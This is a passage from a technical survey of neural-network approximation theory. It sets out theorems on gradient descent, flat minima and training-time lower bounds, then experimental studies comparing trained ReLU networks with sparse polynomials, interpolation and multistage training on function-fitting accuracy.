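Yang and Li change gradient descent so that it keeps only the eigenvectors corresponding to low-degree polynomials. For a target of degree $k$, the squared error is of order $d^k/n$ once $n$ is at least of order $d^{2k}$. They also give a way to find $k$ from the data, so the method adapts to the target's degree, but its error still grows with the dimension of the space of all polynomials of that degree.

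According to Kohler and colleagues, it is an open question whether gradient descent attains the fast least-squares rates for compositions of functions with few variables when neither the network size nor the number of steps grows exponentially with the sample size.

### Large steps and flat minima

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a result for ReLU networks outside the kernel regime. It considers networks with one input and one hidden layer, trained with a constant step size $\eta$. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1 and gradient descent moves away. Gradient descent with large steps can therefore settle only in flat minima.

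Qiao and colleagues show that flat minima correspond to functions whose slope changes little. A weighted total of the changes in slope is at most

$$\frac1\eta - \frac12$$

plus a term of the order of the noise and the root mean squared error, up to logarithms. Passing through noise of size 1 at 100 equally spaced points would take slopes of order 100 that change at almost every point, for a total of order 10,000. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first part of the bound is 9.5, so the network cannot settle on such a function.

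Under mild assumptions, the squared error away from the edges of the data is of order $n^{-4/5}$, up to logarithmic factors. Donoho and Johnstone proved that linear methods cannot do better than $n^{-3/4}$ over functions with a bounded total change in slope, so here the trained network's error shrinks faster than that of any fixed kernel method. But the theorem describes the minima where gradient descent can settle and does not prove that gradient descent reaches one.

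### A lower limit on training time

Na and Yang (2026), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, prove a negative result for networks with one hidden layer in the mean-field regime. These networks average the outputs of their $N$ units, so each unit has a weight of $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$. Changing the network's output by 1 then requires the units to move by an amount that does not shrink with $N$, and the features can change during training.

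Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, and the inputs are uniform on the cube. The activation may be ReLU or any other Lipschitz function. For every whole number $s < d/2$, there is a target with $s$ continuous derivatives for which the squared error at time $t$ does not stay below any constant multiple of $t^{-\gamma}$, whenever

$$\gamma > \frac{4s}{d - 2s} .$$

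The result holds for any width and any number of samples, and even for training on the exact risk. For $s = 2$, ignoring constants, reaching a squared error of 0.0001 takes a training time of about 1,000 with 10 inputs, $10^8$ with 20 and $10^{48}$ with 100.

This is because the weights can grow only slowly. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights. The distance the weights cover by time $t$ is therefore at most $\sqrt t$ times the square root of the initial loss, and their mean square grows at most in proportion to $t$. A unit with output weight $a$ and incoming weights $v$ has a slope of at most $|a|\,\|v\|$, which is at most half of $a^2 + \|v\|^2$. The average of $|a|\,\|v\|$ over the units, which is essentially the network's Barron norm, therefore grows at most in proportion to $t$.

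Na and Yang show that, for some functions with $s$ derivatives, the $L^2$ error of approximation with Barron norm at most $\kappa$ cannot fall faster than $\kappa^{-2s/(d-2s)}$. A rough comparison explains the exponent. Averages over $m$ random points are within about $\kappa/\sqrt m$ of the true averages for all functions of Barron norm at most $\kappa$ at once, but a function with $s$ derivatives can vanish at all $m$ points and still have a true average of order $m^{-s/d}$. These two quantities are equal when $\kappa = m^{1/2 - s/d}$, and then $m^{-s/d} = \kappa^{-2s/(d-2s)}$. Substituting $\kappa \approx t$ and squaring the error gives the exponent in the theorem.

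This limit applies to the worst-case target, and only to shallow networks. It is compatible with the positive theorems above, which allow training time to grow quickly with the dimension for a fixed accuracy.

### Randomly drawn networks that fit the data

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) derives a guarantee directly from approximation bounds, though not for gradient descent. Its procedure draws the weights of a ReLU network uniformly from all bounded choices that fit the data to within a tolerance $\tau$. The procedure is infeasible for a network of realistic size, but it is meant to show how a network can generalize without help from the optimizer.

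Suppose a small network of width $N_0$ and depth $L_0$ is within $\tau/2$ of the target everywhere. We draw a large network of width $N$ and depth $L$ that fits $m$ noiseless samples. To make the large network imitate the small one, we choose $N_0$ units in each layer and restrict their incoming weights, keeping those from all other units near zero. This restricts about $N_0NL$ weights and leaves the rest free. If each restricted weight falls in the required range with probability $1/q$, at least a fraction $q^{-N_0NL}$ of all large networks imitate the small one.

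A network that is wrong by more than $\tau$ on a fraction $\delta$ of inputs fits $m$ random samples with probability at most $e^{-\delta m}$. Once $\delta m$ exceeds $N_0NL\log q$, the good networks outnumber the bad ones among those that fit the data. In general, $\log q$ grows in proportion to $L_0$, because a small change in an early weight can grow from layer to layer. Up to logarithms, the drawn network is therefore wrong on at most a fraction

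$$\frac{N_0L_0\,NL}{m}$$

of inputs. For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 5, the numerator is 150,000, although the large network has about four million weights.

For a Hölder target, Madhow and Wang use an approximation theorem by Ohn and Kim. If the small network has width of order $\tau^{-d/s}$ and the large one is only slightly wider, the fraction is of order $\tau^{-2d/s}/m$. Setting this equal to $\tau$ gives a mean absolute error of order $m^{-s/(s+2d)}$.

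A smaller approximating network improves the bound. Nagler's fully connected networks of fixed depth have bounded weights and a width of about $\tau^{-d/(2s)}$. With these networks, the same theorem gives a bound of $m^{-s/(s+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $s = d = 2$ and a million samples, the error bound falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Both values are far above the error of $10^{-6}$ that classical methods reach from a million well-placed noiseless samples.

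The guarantee weakens quickly when labels are wrong. Corrupting $k$ of the $m$ labels adds a term of order $NL_0k$ to the numerator, because the network must fit the corrupted labels too. With 1% of the labels corrupted and a width of 100, the bound is about 1. In ordinary regression every label is noisy, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

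## How accurate trained ReLU networks are in experiments

Experiments can measure how accurate networks of ordinary size become under ordinary training, a question that the theorems about gradient descent leave open. On very smooth functions, trained networks usually stop at three or four correct digits, although much more accurate networks exist. In studies that separate the possible causes, training is usually the main limit on accuracy. On rougher functions, and on formulas built from simple steps, trained networks often beat classical methods.

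### Networks against sparse polynomials

The theory-to-practice gap takes its name from Adcock and Dexter (2020), *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on exact values of known functions, mostly at up to about 1,000 random points in the cube with coordinates between −1 and 1. The networks had 1 to 20 hidden layers and up to 800 units per layer. They used Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Each result is an average over 20 sets of random points. The error is the root mean squared error divided by the root mean square of the target, so an error of 0.001 means three correct digits.

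The competing method, compressed sensing, fits a combination of about 3,000 Legendre polynomials to the same samples. It keeps a weighted sum of the coefficients' absolute values small, which pushes most coefficients towards zero. It can determine the few large coefficients even with fewer samples than polynomials.

| Target | Inputs | Best networks | Sparse polynomials |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\exp(-(\cos x_1 + \dots + \cos x_8)/64)$ | 8 | 3 digits | nearly 8 digits |
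| a less smooth function, much steeper in some inputs than in others | 8 | error about 0.004 | error about 0.02 |
| 1 if $x_1 + \dots + x_d \ge 0$, otherwise 0 | 2 and 4 | at most 2 digits | no convergence |

For $\log(\sin(10x) + 2) + \sin x$, a smooth function of one variable, the larger networks were about as accurate as the polynomials. When the function oscillated ten times as fast, a network with 20 hidden layers needed about 700 samples to match the polynomials. Overall, the networks rarely exceeded four digits of accuracy on smooth functions, while the polynomials reliably reached six or seven.

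The first row of the table is the most striking, but two details of the set-up weaken it. First, the target hardly varies, so a constant already has a relative error of only 0.006. Second, Adcock and Dexter fitted the polynomials in double precision, but most network runs used single precision and stopped once the mean squared training error fell to $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a root mean square of 0.0007. A network that stops there has about three correct digits, however good the optimizer is.

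Their double-precision runs are better evidence. These lasted up to 200,000 passes through the data, with a stopping threshold of $5 \times 10^{-16}$ for the mean squared error, which is a root-mean-square error of about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Accuracy improved on some problems but was still typically no better than four digits, and the 20-layer network for the one-variable function became less accurate. Adcock and Dexter report that training reached such tolerances, so much of the remaining error must have arisen between the samples. Many networks fit the same data, and training found one that was inaccurate elsewhere. The samples contained enough information, since the polynomials recovered the function from them. Larger networks did not solve the problem either. On the first function in the table, the most accurate networks had between 1,000 and 100,000 parameters, and errors grew as networks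 became wider and deeper than that.

The function with a jump is different. A steep enough ramp, which needs only a handful of weights, can approximate it as closely as one likes in the $L^2$ norm. In one dimension, a relative error of 0.01 requires a slope of about 830, and each further digit of accuracy requires a slope a hundred times steeper. Adcock and Dexter observe that the trained weights never grew large enough for high accuracy. The data also limit accuracy. A thousand random samples locate the jump only to within about 0.001, and misplacing it by that much already gives a relative error of 0.03, so a better optimizer would not have found a third digit.

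In another test with noisy samples, the error of both methods was roughly their error without noise plus the standard deviation of the noise. This would be expected if the networks fit the noisy values closely instead of averaging out the noise.

### Spikes between the samples

Some of the 20-layer networks in this study met the training tolerance on noiseless data but still had a sharp spike between two sample points. Berner and colleagues found the same problem in the fit described in the first section, where a network trained on 1,000 samples of $\log(\sin(50x) + 2) + \sin(5x)$ had an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19. The largest gap between 1,000 random points in a unit interval is typically about 0.007, and over such a gap a straight line is off by at most about 0.015. Joining the samples with straight lines would therefore have given a largest error less than a tenth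 of the network's. This points to training, rather than the data or the class of piecewise linear functions, as the source of the 0.19 error.

Berner and colleagues also ran 8,640 experiments in which the targets were random ReLU networks with one or three inputs. They used between 100 and 100,000 samples and 40 targets, and tried three widths, three batch sizes and three random seeds for each combination. They reported the best training setting's results on its hardest target. The largest error was clearly above the average error throughout, and with one input it seemed to level off as the number of samples grew.

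In one run with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027 and the root mean squared error was 0.00039. The target had narrow spikes that fell between the samples, so the data limited the accuracy. With 100,000 samples of a function of one variable, neighbouring points are only about 0.00001 apart, so gaps in the data are a less plausible cause of error. Optimization is a more likely cause, though the experimental design cannot separate the two.

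### Error against network size

One can also compare experiment with theory by training networks of many sizes and measuring how fast the error falls as the number of weights $W$ grows. If a network fits a linear function on each of about $W$ cells, its error on a smooth target falls like $W^{-s/d}$ with $s = 2$, so its squared error falls like $W^{-4/d}$.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, propose that well-trained networks follow this law, with $d$ the intrinsic dimension of the data. They trained networks to imitate larger, random ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 600 units and 2 to 19 active inputs. They drew new random inputs at every step so that the data could not run out. They then estimated $d$ from the distances between neighbouring activations in the last hidden layer of the trained networks. For squared error, four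 divided by the measured exponent was close to this $d$, which was usually a little below the number of active inputs.

Two variations support the explanation. When the target was the sum of a function of three inputs and a function of six others, the six-input function determined the slope, as the composition theorems would suggest. Training on the $p$-th power of the error instead of its square changed the exponent to about $2p/d$, as the argument about cells predicts. Outside regression, the agreement was good for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, but for a language model the slope suggested a dimension of 53, while the measured dimension was above 90.

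The power law stopped holding beyond some network size, even though the data were unlimited and noiseless. Sharma and Kaplan do not fully understand why, but suspect that optimization failed, perhaps because of numerical precision. So network size limited the accuracy of the smaller networks, while optimization probably limited that of the larger ones.

None of these slopes matches the doubled exponent of very deep networks, which would make the squared error fall like $W^{-8/d}$. The experiment did not test for that exponent, because it requires depth to grow with $W$ and the trained networks had a fixed, small number of layers.

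*Precision Machine Learning* (Michaud, Liu and Tegmark, 2022) compares how well ReLU networks and simplex interpolation fit formulas from physics. Simplex interpolation divides the input region into triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, with corners at the data points and fits a linear function on each. Both methods received the same data and had the same number of parameters, $W$. The interpolation error fell like $W^{-2/d}$ for $d$ inputs, as expected. The networks did worse than interpolation with one or two inputs but better with more, where their error at first often fell like $W^{-1}$, as if the problem had only two inputs. At that rate, using ten times as many parameters on a problem with six inputs reduces the error by a factor of 10, compared with 2.2 for interpolation.

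Michaud and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the formulas, which are compositions of operations on at most two numbers. For compositions of smooth two-variable functions, the approximation rate is $W^{-1}$ in any dimension, so training seems to reach a rate that had been proved only for the best network. To test this explanation, they built networks with a separate module for each operation in the formula. The error of these networks fell with size at about the same rate as that of ordinary networks, and was slightly lower. The similar rates are good evidence for the explanation, but they do not prove that the ordinary networks contained such modules. The advantage over interpolation also faded for large networks, where optimization error dominated.

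The law can fail even for functions of one variable. Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, fitted $x^2$ with a single hidden layer of 10 to 50 units and took the median over 1,000 random starts for each width. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) proves that no such ReLU network of width $N$ can approximate $x^2/2$ on the unit interval with a root mean squared error below $(N+1)^{-2}/(12\sqrt5)$. The squared error can therefore fall no faster than $N^{-4}$. The trained networks' squared error fell at this rate at first, but then slowed to $N^{-1}$, so doubling the width halved the error instead of dividing it by 16.

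Liu and Tegmark attributed the slower rate to averaging, since a wide network may contain many small subnetworks that each solve the problem with independent errors. According to a note now on the paper, this theory is questionable but the measurements stand. Whatever the mechanism, optimization limited the accuracy, because data were plentiful and more accurate networks of the same width exist.

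### How many linear pieces trained networks have

The sawtooth in the second section has exponentially many linear pieces, which is how deep ReLU networks can approximate very smooth functions with few units. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained fully connected networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and counted the linear pieces along straight lines through the input space. Before training, a line crossed about as many pieces as the network had units. The number fell slightly early in training and then recovered, always staying within a small factor of the number of units. A network with three layers of 32 units thus has roughly 96 pieces along a line, while Telgarsky's counting lemma allows up to $64^3 = 262{,}144$.

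A unit adds a kink wherever its input crosses the threshold at which it switches on. In the sawtooth network, the inputs to the later units swing up and down across precisely placed thresholds, so these units add many kinks. With random weights of ordinary size, a typical unit's input crosses its threshold only about once along a line. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a hand-built sawtooth network, most of the teeth disappeared.

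Classifying digits may be too easy to require many regions. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) therefore trained networks to memorize random labels, which requires a function that changes often. For points in a plane, the paper predicted half the square of the number of units, or 4,608 regions for 96 units. Memorization raised the number by only a small factor, whatever the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights. Network size did not keep the count low, since the architecture allows many more regions. Training failed on the hardest version of the task, perhaps because of the network's size.

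The number of pieces affects how accurately a network can approximate smooth targets. The squaring network with 29 units has 1,024 pieces and an error of about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ on $x^2$. A network with 29 units and about 29 pieces has an error of at least 0.00015, about 600 times as large. However, Hanin and Rolnick did not study smooth regression, and their theorem assumes that slopes inside the network stay moderate, which training does not guarantee. In the simulations that Schmidt-Hieber cites, training learned the multiplication network, but only from a carefully chosen starting point.

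### Better optimizers and training in stages

Smooth activation functions make it easier to see how much accuracy training loses, because some targets then need only a few units. Let $\sigma$ be a smooth activation such as the hyperbolic tangent, and choose $b$ so that $\sigma''(b) \ne 0$. For small $h$,

$$\sigma(b + h(u+v)) + \sigma(b - h(u+v)) - \sigma(b + h(u-v)) - \sigma(b - h(u-v)) \approx 4h^2\sigma''(b)\,uv ,$$

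because the constant and linear terms cancel and the squares leave $(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2 = 4uv$. Dividing by $4h^2\sigma''(b)$ gives a network with four hidden units that multiplies two numbers with an error of order $h^2$.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on $x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 + x_3y_3$, which needs only 12 such units, four for each product. The error fell slowly and smoothly as the networks grew, and it stayed at least ten orders of magnitude above the limit of double precision, about $10^{-16}$. The four-unit formula can't reach that limit either, because a small $h$ requires output weights of order $1/h^2$, which magnify rounding errors. It is accurate to about $10^{-8}$ at best, but the trained networks' errors were still far larger, around $10^{-2}$. Michaud and colleagues attribute these errors to optimization, since a small network suffices to represent the function.

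They describe the training loss near a good solution as a long, narrow canyon. The gradient points mostly at the steep walls, so Adam bounces between them and makes little progress along the almost flat floor. BFGS, an older optimizer, estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients and can move along the floor. On polynomials of one variable, hyperbolic tangent networks of width 40 trained with BFGS reached an error of about $10^{-7}$.

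Michaud and colleagues then reduced the error further by training in stages. They trained one network of width 20, multiplied its remaining error by a large constant, trained a second network on the result and added the two. On one-variable problems, this reduced the error by another five to six orders of magnitude, to about $10^{-14}$ in the best cases. The benefit shrank quickly as the number of variables grew. On the six-variable sum of products, BFGS and staged training together reduced the error only from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$. BFGS is also impractical for large networks, because its curvature matrix has $W^2$ entries for a network with $W$ weights, or $10^{12}$ for a million weights.

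*Multi-stage Neural Networks* (Wang and Lai, 2023) developed the same idea further. It reports that getting a single network's error below about $10^{-5}$ is difficult, even with a large network and long training, and that several stages can bring the error close to $10^{-16}$. The error left by the first network is typically a small, rapidly oscillating function, which a new network would learn slowly because of spectral bias. Each stage therefore divides the remaining error by its root mean square and rescales the inputs, so that the next network fits a function of moderate size and frequency. *Spectrum-Informed Multistage Neural Networks* (2024) also reports that this method reaches machine precision for regression with one input. Since more training of the right kind removes nearly all of the error, optimization must have limited the accuracy of the single networks.

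Results are mixed on physics problems with more inputs. *Interpolating amplitudes* (2024) tests several methods on scattering amplitudes, functions that determine the probabilities of particle collisions and take a lot of computation to evaluate. On four of the five test functions, networks were more accurate than classical interpolation at low and medium precision. With more training data, the networks stopped improving and the classical methods became more accurate. The networks did worse on the fifth function, the only one with two inputs. A transformer designed for particle physics performed much like an ordinary fully connected network. The paper lists too few training steps, noise in the data and overfitting as possible reasons for the plateau, but its experiments don't show which is responsible.

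### Training only the last layer

Constructions from approximation theory can also be used to train networks. Adcock and Dexter prove a "practical existence theorem", which specifies a network and a loss function and gives a guarantee for the trained network.

The hidden layers are a fixed ReLU network whose outputs $\Phi_\nu(x)$ closely imitate Legendre polynomials, using multiplication modules like those of the second section. The label $\nu = (\nu_1, \dots, \nu_d)$ lists the polynomial's degree in each input. Training chooses only the output weights $c_\nu$ in $\phi(x) = \sum_\nu c_\nu \Phi_\nu(x)$, by minimizing

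$$\sqrt{\frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m (\phi(x_i) - f(x_i))^2} \;+\; \lambda \sum_\nu u_\nu |c_\nu| , \qquad u_\nu = \prod_{j=1}^d \sqrt{2\nu_j + 1} .$$

The penalty favours a few polynomials of low degree. Because $\phi$ is linear in the output weights, the problem is convex.

The network contains all polynomials for which the product of the numbers $\nu_j + 1$ is at most $k + 1$, where $\nu_j$ is the degree in $x_j$ and $k$ is a whole number. In the experiments with eight inputs, the competing method used the same kind of set with $k = 26$. That set has 3,023 polynomials, including $x_1^{26}$ and $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ but not $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$. Allowing every degree up to 26 in each input would have given 280 billion.

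The theorem covers analytic functions, which are smoother than any Hölder class requires. With high probability over the random sample points, the uniform error is at most a constant times

$$\exp(-\gamma\,k^{1/d}) ,$$

where $k$ can be of order $\sqrt m$ up to logarithms and $\gamma$ depends on $d$ and on how far the function extends into the complex plane. The guarantee therefore holds at every input, which least squares over ordinary networks does not offer. But it is weak in high dimensions. For eight inputs, $k = 30$ and a function that extends moderately far in each variable, the exponential is only about 0.5, even though the sparse polynomials reached nearly eight digits in practice.

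Adcock, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions*, prove a version whose rate does not depend on the dimension. They allow infinitely many inputs but assume that the later ones matter less and less. A number $p$ between 0 and 1 measures how quickly the influence of the inputs falls off, with smaller values meaning a faster decline. The $L^2$ error of the trained network is then of order

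$$\left(\frac{m}{(\log m)^4}\right)^{1/2 - 1/p} ,$$

and no method can achieve a faster rate than $m^{1/2 - 1/p}$ on this class. For $p = 1/2$, ten times as many samples make the error about 32 times smaller, ignoring the logarithm. Data are now the limit, because the method comes within a logarithmic factor of what any algorithm can extract from $m$ samples. That factor is large at ordinary sample sizes, however. For $m = 1{,}000$, $(\log m)^4$ is about 2,300, so the bound says nothing until there are several thousand samples.

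This method is less flexible than ordinary training. The trained network is in effect a sparse polynomial written as a ReLU network, so it does well where polynomials do and, like them, fails on functions with jumps. Adcock and Dexter expect no advantage over fitting the polynomials directly and do not claim that the method is practical or numerically stable. An ordinary network, trained in all its layers, can handle both smooth functions and functions with jumps using the same procedure. But Adcock and colleagues expect current proof techniques for such networks to give a rate of $m^{-1/2}$ at best, however small $p$ is.
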